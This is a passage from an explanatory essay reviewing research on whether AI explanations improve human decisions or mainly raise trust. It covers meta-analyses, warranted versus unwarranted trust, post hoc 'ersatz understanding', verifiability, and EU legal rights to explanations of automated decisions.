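| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 (9 articles) | Correct decisions | AI advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Correct decisions | No AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |

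With a correlation of 0.196, explainability accounted for about 4 percent of the variance in trust. Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in the body of the article, and it is weak by the thresholds they cite. The relationship also varied a lot between studies. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a new study would usually lie between 0.01 and 0.37, so in some settings explainability may be almost unrelated to trust.

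The data also have problems. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies and mixed studies that did not report statistics. Yet they write that 30 of their 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and they do not explain how these yielded correlations. The article also gives the average correlation as both 0.196 and 0.194, with different test statistics. The average is plausible given the surveys and experiments discussed so far, but the narrow confidence interval makes it look more certain than it is.

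Both meta-analyses found that people perform clearly better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but that explanations add very little to the advice alone. Haag's average effect of 0.09 for adding explanations is statistically significant and the 2022 average of 0.07 is not, mainly because Haag had 7,706 participants for this comparison and the earlier analysis had 999. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a summary of another meta-analysis with more than 300 effect sizes, explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

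An average near zero can result from large effects in both directions. In the 2022 analysis, the estimated range for the true effect of adding explanations in a new study was −0.59 to 0.74. In Haag's data, however, a few unusual results produced most of the variation. Leaving out five of them reduced *I*² from 50 to 15 percent and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. The average effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for explanations based on input features, 0.07 for examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to decide differently.

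Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering problems such as unclear randomisation and the exclusion of participants after assignment. The signature experiment by Hamm and colleagues, which found no significant effect on correct answers, excluded participants in this way. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

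Explanations appear to be more closely related to trust than to good decisions. The correlation of 0.196 with trust would correspond to a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations in an experiment with two equal groups, more than four times Haag's estimate for performance. This comparison is rough because Haag's studies compared separate groups on decisions that were objectively right or wrong, while the trust correlations may include ratings of explainability. Common method variance can inflate correlations based on such ratings, so the correlation probably overstates how much adding an explanation would increase trust.

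A small gain in accuracy also does not show that people became more discerning. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points (an assumed value), an effect of 0.09 is about 1.1 points. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, people would gain that much by indiscriminately following two more recommendations in every hundred. Haag analysed only the share of correct decisions, so the average effect could reflect better judgement about when to follow the AI, slightly more trust in it, or both.

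## Arguments over whether felt understanding can justify trust

Explanations appear to raise trust more than they improve decisions. Whether the extra trust is a benefit depends partly on its cause. One loan officer may trust the software because of its good record and another because its charts look professional, yet both could give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

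Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to tell these officers apart. In their account, people always trust an AI to do something specific, such as predict defaults correctly or treat all postcodes alike. They call this a contract, and an AI is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the AI less trustworthy would lower the trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted, even if the AI is trustworthy.

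Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a well-designed interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both better interfaces and better models, so people who judge by the interface will often end up with a good model. But their trust would stay the same if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the quality of the model, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

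The same test works for felt understanding. In the loan example, the chart raised felt understanding by 0.5 points, which added 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 points of trust. Suppose the bank switches to much less accurate software with the same style of chart, and the chart now raises felt understanding by 0.4 points. Trust then rises by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 points. Even if we assume that felt understanding affects trust, only 0.06 points of the original gain depended on the quality of the software.

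Truss and colleagues changed the texts that came with their charts but not the quality of the models, so their experiment does not show how much of the added trust was warranted. Other results suggest that people would often still feel they understood a model if it got worse. Kim and colleagues' participants rated justifications for wrong answers almost as highly as those for right ones, and Nizette and colleagues increased participants' sense that they understood an AI that did not exist. But these encounters were brief, and a loan officer who has watched several approved borrowers default might start to doubt that they understand the software.

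*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) points out that trust can depend on an AI's quality and still be too high, for example if trust falls only slightly when the AI gets much worse.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that understanding can produce warranted trust only if the user grasps how the model really reasons and that reasoning matches what the user already has grounds to consider sound. Felt understanding guarantees neither condition, and even someone who can follow every step of a small decision tree for loan decisions may know too little about lending to judge whether the steps make sense. The other source of warranted trust is the AI's behaviour, such as its results on a suitable test, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

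Real understanding can even make a poor model useful. Suppose the software is right for 90 percent of salaried applicants and 10 percent of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large, so it is right half the time overall. An officer who learns this pattern from an explanation can follow the software for salaried applicants, do the opposite for the others, and be right 90 percent of the time. An officer who only feels well informed and follows every recommendation will be right 50 percent of the time.

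### When the AI is better than the alternative

Unwarranted trust may seem a minor problem when people are turning down a better service. Suppose an app classifies 95 of 100 moles correctly and a doctor classifies 85 correctly. If 100 patients choose the doctor because the app seems opaque, ten more of them will get a wrong result than if they had used the app. Their preference may also rest on a mistake, since Cadario and colleagues found that people overrate their understanding of doctors.

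Patients accept many treatments they do not understand. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) compares relying on verified AI outputs to the way patients who know nothing about how drugs work rely on medical expertise. If patients can take a pill without feeling that they understand it, it seems unfair to require that feeling before they use an app, and a simple diagram that provides it helps them by removing an obstacle. People also make better decisions on average when they follow a good AI more often. Ferrario and Loi generally want trust to be warranted, but they accept that unwarranted trust may sometimes benefit everyone affected.

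But the comparison with drugs shows only that people can reasonably trust something without understanding it, not that feeling they understand it is a good reason to trust it. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) uses the same comparison to argue for testing. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts use and scrutinise it. This gives them a good reason to trust the drug, because the FDA would probably have rejected it if it did not work.

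A diagram of how an app compares moles could look just as convincing for an inaccurate app as for an accurate one. The diagram might persuade ten patients to choose the app over a doctor who is right 85 percent of the time. Together, they can expect one more correct result if the app is right 95 percent of the time, and one fewer if it is right 75 percent of the time.

Someone therefore has to establish that the AI is better before encouraging people to use it. Telling people that it is better may then be at least as persuasive as an explanation, since perceived accuracy predicted trust more strongly than felt understanding did in Rehman's survey. Ferrario and Loi concede that physicians may find evidence of reliability harder to accept without an explanation. Adding a truthful explanation to that evidence seems defensible, because the evidence gives people a good reason for their trust even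 if the explanation is what persuades them.

### When an explanation stops people checking

People who feel they understand an AI may stop looking for its mistakes. Babic and colleagues are most concerned about post hoc explanations, which come from a separate algorithm. For a complex model *f* that diagnoses scans, this algorithm finds a simpler function *g* whose outputs are close to those of *f*, often only for scans similar to the patient's. Developers fit *g* to the model's predictions, not to the patients' true diagnoses. The doctor sees an explanation based on *g*, even though the diagnosis comes from *f*.

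The two functions cannot match perfectly, because if they did, the hospital could use *g* instead. Babic and colleagues therefore call what doctors gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, and investigators who rely on *g* after a misdiagnosis may misidentify the cause. Interpretable models, such as short decision trees, avoid these problems because the function that makes the decision is simple enough to read.

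This argument probably underrates good approximations. If *g* agreed with *f* on 95 of every 100 scans, a doctor who had learned *g* could predict the model's output very well. But the doctor would not know which five scans were the exceptions, and a reassuring explanation could do the most harm on those.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the concern to people who ask chatbots for personal advice. It argues that a confident, well-ordered answer can make a problem feel settled, so people are less likely to seek a second opinion. This is a plausible inference from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, but data on how often people sought second opinions would make it more convincing.

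Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little chance of checking the answers themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, such as a reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before it answers. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published rates of acceptance and error.

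| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table supports this only weakly. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, and traces raised acceptance only of right answers. With 25 people per condition, each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so even a difference of 10 points could be due to chance. The apparent advantage of giving arguments both for and against could be due to chance too.

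Participants judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly with traces, the same as with arguments on both sides. Yet they rated traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Felt understanding was therefore a poor guide to which explanation would help them. The study cannot show whether explanations stop people from checking, because its design prevented participants from checking.

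If one-sided explanations are a hazard, designers could change them instead of removing them. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) suggest interfaces that prompt reflection. A physician who sees an AI's estimate of a patient's chance of surviving one year might first have to answer a few questions or complete a checklist. Gerke also co-wrote the warning about ersatz understanding, so the two positions are compatible. But the studies Kostick-Quenet and Gerke cite tested such prompts in other settings, such as choosing privacy options, and a busy physician might tick the boxes without thinking.

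### Evidence of performance and the chance to verify

Babic and colleagues would rather regulators focused on how well a device works in the hands of its intended users, and required clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. When they wrote, manufacturers had brought most AI-based medical devices to the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. Trust based on a good trial does well on the warrant test, because a worse device would probably have produced worse results.

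Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that explanations help people with individual decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Someone who doubts this would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, they can check it in seconds, even though the drawing doesn't show how the AI found it.

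An explanation's usefulness depends on whether it fits the question. If a drawn route runs through a wall, the AI made a mistake, but another route may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit doesn't help much, but the shortest routes to all three would answer it.

When people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Write *p* for the chance that the AI is right and *h* for the chance that the person is right alone. If the person accepts every correct answer and otherwise solves the problem themselves, then

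accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI is right 10 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. Together they are right 82 percent of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82), so the person gains from the AI without trusting it.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. People with the AI did so in at most three of the other 24, and in those three they did as well without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. The five successes were also on tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, which differ in many ways from predicting crime or income.

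Loan officers cannot verify a recommendation in this way, because no chart can show whether an applicant will repay. Two applicants may have identical records, yet one may repay and the other may not. If appropriate reliance means following advice only when it is right, an officer who approves both on the software's advice has relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. The officer then needs to know their own accuracy and the software's on similar applications, and felt understanding provides neither figure.

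The best reply is that performance figures are averages, and a system can do badly on cases that were rare in the test. If the bank tested its software mostly on salaried applicants, a high score is little evidence that it works for seasonal workers. A chart showing that the software treats every gap between seasonal jobs as unemployment could alert the officer to the problem, although it would not verify any decision. Accuracy is also only one of the things people may trust software to provide. Software can predict defaults well and still discriminate, so discrimination has to be tested for separately.

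Fok and Weld accept that explanations can expose such faults, but think this seldom helps in practice. An AI may give a sensible reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a right one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study in which 25 percent of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct ratings of news reliability. Someone who rejected every answer with a bad explanation would have rejected those correct ratings.

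### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ferrario and Loi define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and verifying an answer is a form of monitoring. In the full version of trust, the user monitors the AI less because they believe it is trustworthy. An explanation therefore fosters trust only if it justifies that belief and the belief justifies monitoring the AI less.

They doubt that explanations can do this for users. Tests can establish that an AI is reliable without any explanation, and a doctor who studies explanations of doubtful results is monitoring the AI more closely. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI that is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience. A heat map shows the AI relied on pixels far from the patient's skin lesion, so the dermatologist keeps their own diagnosis.

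The patient, who relies on the dermatologist and the AI together, is the one who can now trust more. Ferrario and Loi note the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI in medicine only if it can trust doctors not to trust AI completely. They suggest that patients could treat explainability as a sign of reliability, because it is hard to get data on how accurate a particular doctor is when working with a particular AI.

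That suggestion depends on explanations making the pair more accurate, which Ferrario and Loi argue mainly from first principles. The meta-analyses found that people given explanations with AI advice are barely more accurate than people given the advice alone, so for now explainability is a weak sign. But the definition suggests a better measure for experiments. A log of the officer's screen could show whether the officer still opens the applicant's bank statements, which a questionnaire on trust cannot.

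### What people affected by a decision are owed

An applicant whom the bank refuses doesn't need to trust the software, and may want an explanation because they distrust it. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show an unpaid debt. The software's 95 percent accuracy doesn't help the applicant, but if they learn that the debt led to the refusal, they can have the record corrected. The bank owes them that information even if it lowers their trust.

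Babic and colleagues agree in some cases. If an AI helps decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they recommend using an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients have a claim to a fair procedure.

European law supports part of this claim. After an automated credit check, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the customer must be able to understand and challenge such a decision. This includes learning which personal data the company used and how. Describing how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, but handing over the algorithm is not enough.

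This right applies to automated decisions, but in medicine a doctor usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that human oversight, though meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Borrowers may have a stronger claim. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

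The EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, whereas AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk through Annex I, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Patients may therefore have a weaker claim than Ankolekar suggests. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under this article must let people challenge decisions effectively.

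A legal right to an explanation does not guarantee one that people can use. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose AI gives a lung nodule an 87 percent probability of malignancy and marks the part of the scan it focused on. When the patient asks why the result points to cancer, the radiologist has no answer. More technical detail might not help, because it can overwhelm patients and lead them to defer to the doctor. Between 22 and 58 percent of EU citizens already report difficulty with the health information they need. A company that only has to show it explained a decision could also choose an explanation that satisfies people and makes them less likely to object.

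Ankolekar therefore proposes judging explanations by whether patients can use them. After an appointment, patients should be able to say what the AI recommended, how confident it was and what that means in practice, what its main limitations are, and what alternatives they have. This tests demonstrated understanding of the decision rather than the algorithm. A bank could similarly ask refused applicants which of their data counted against them and what would have changed the result. Applicants who cannot answer will struggle to challenge the refusal, even if they feel they understand it.
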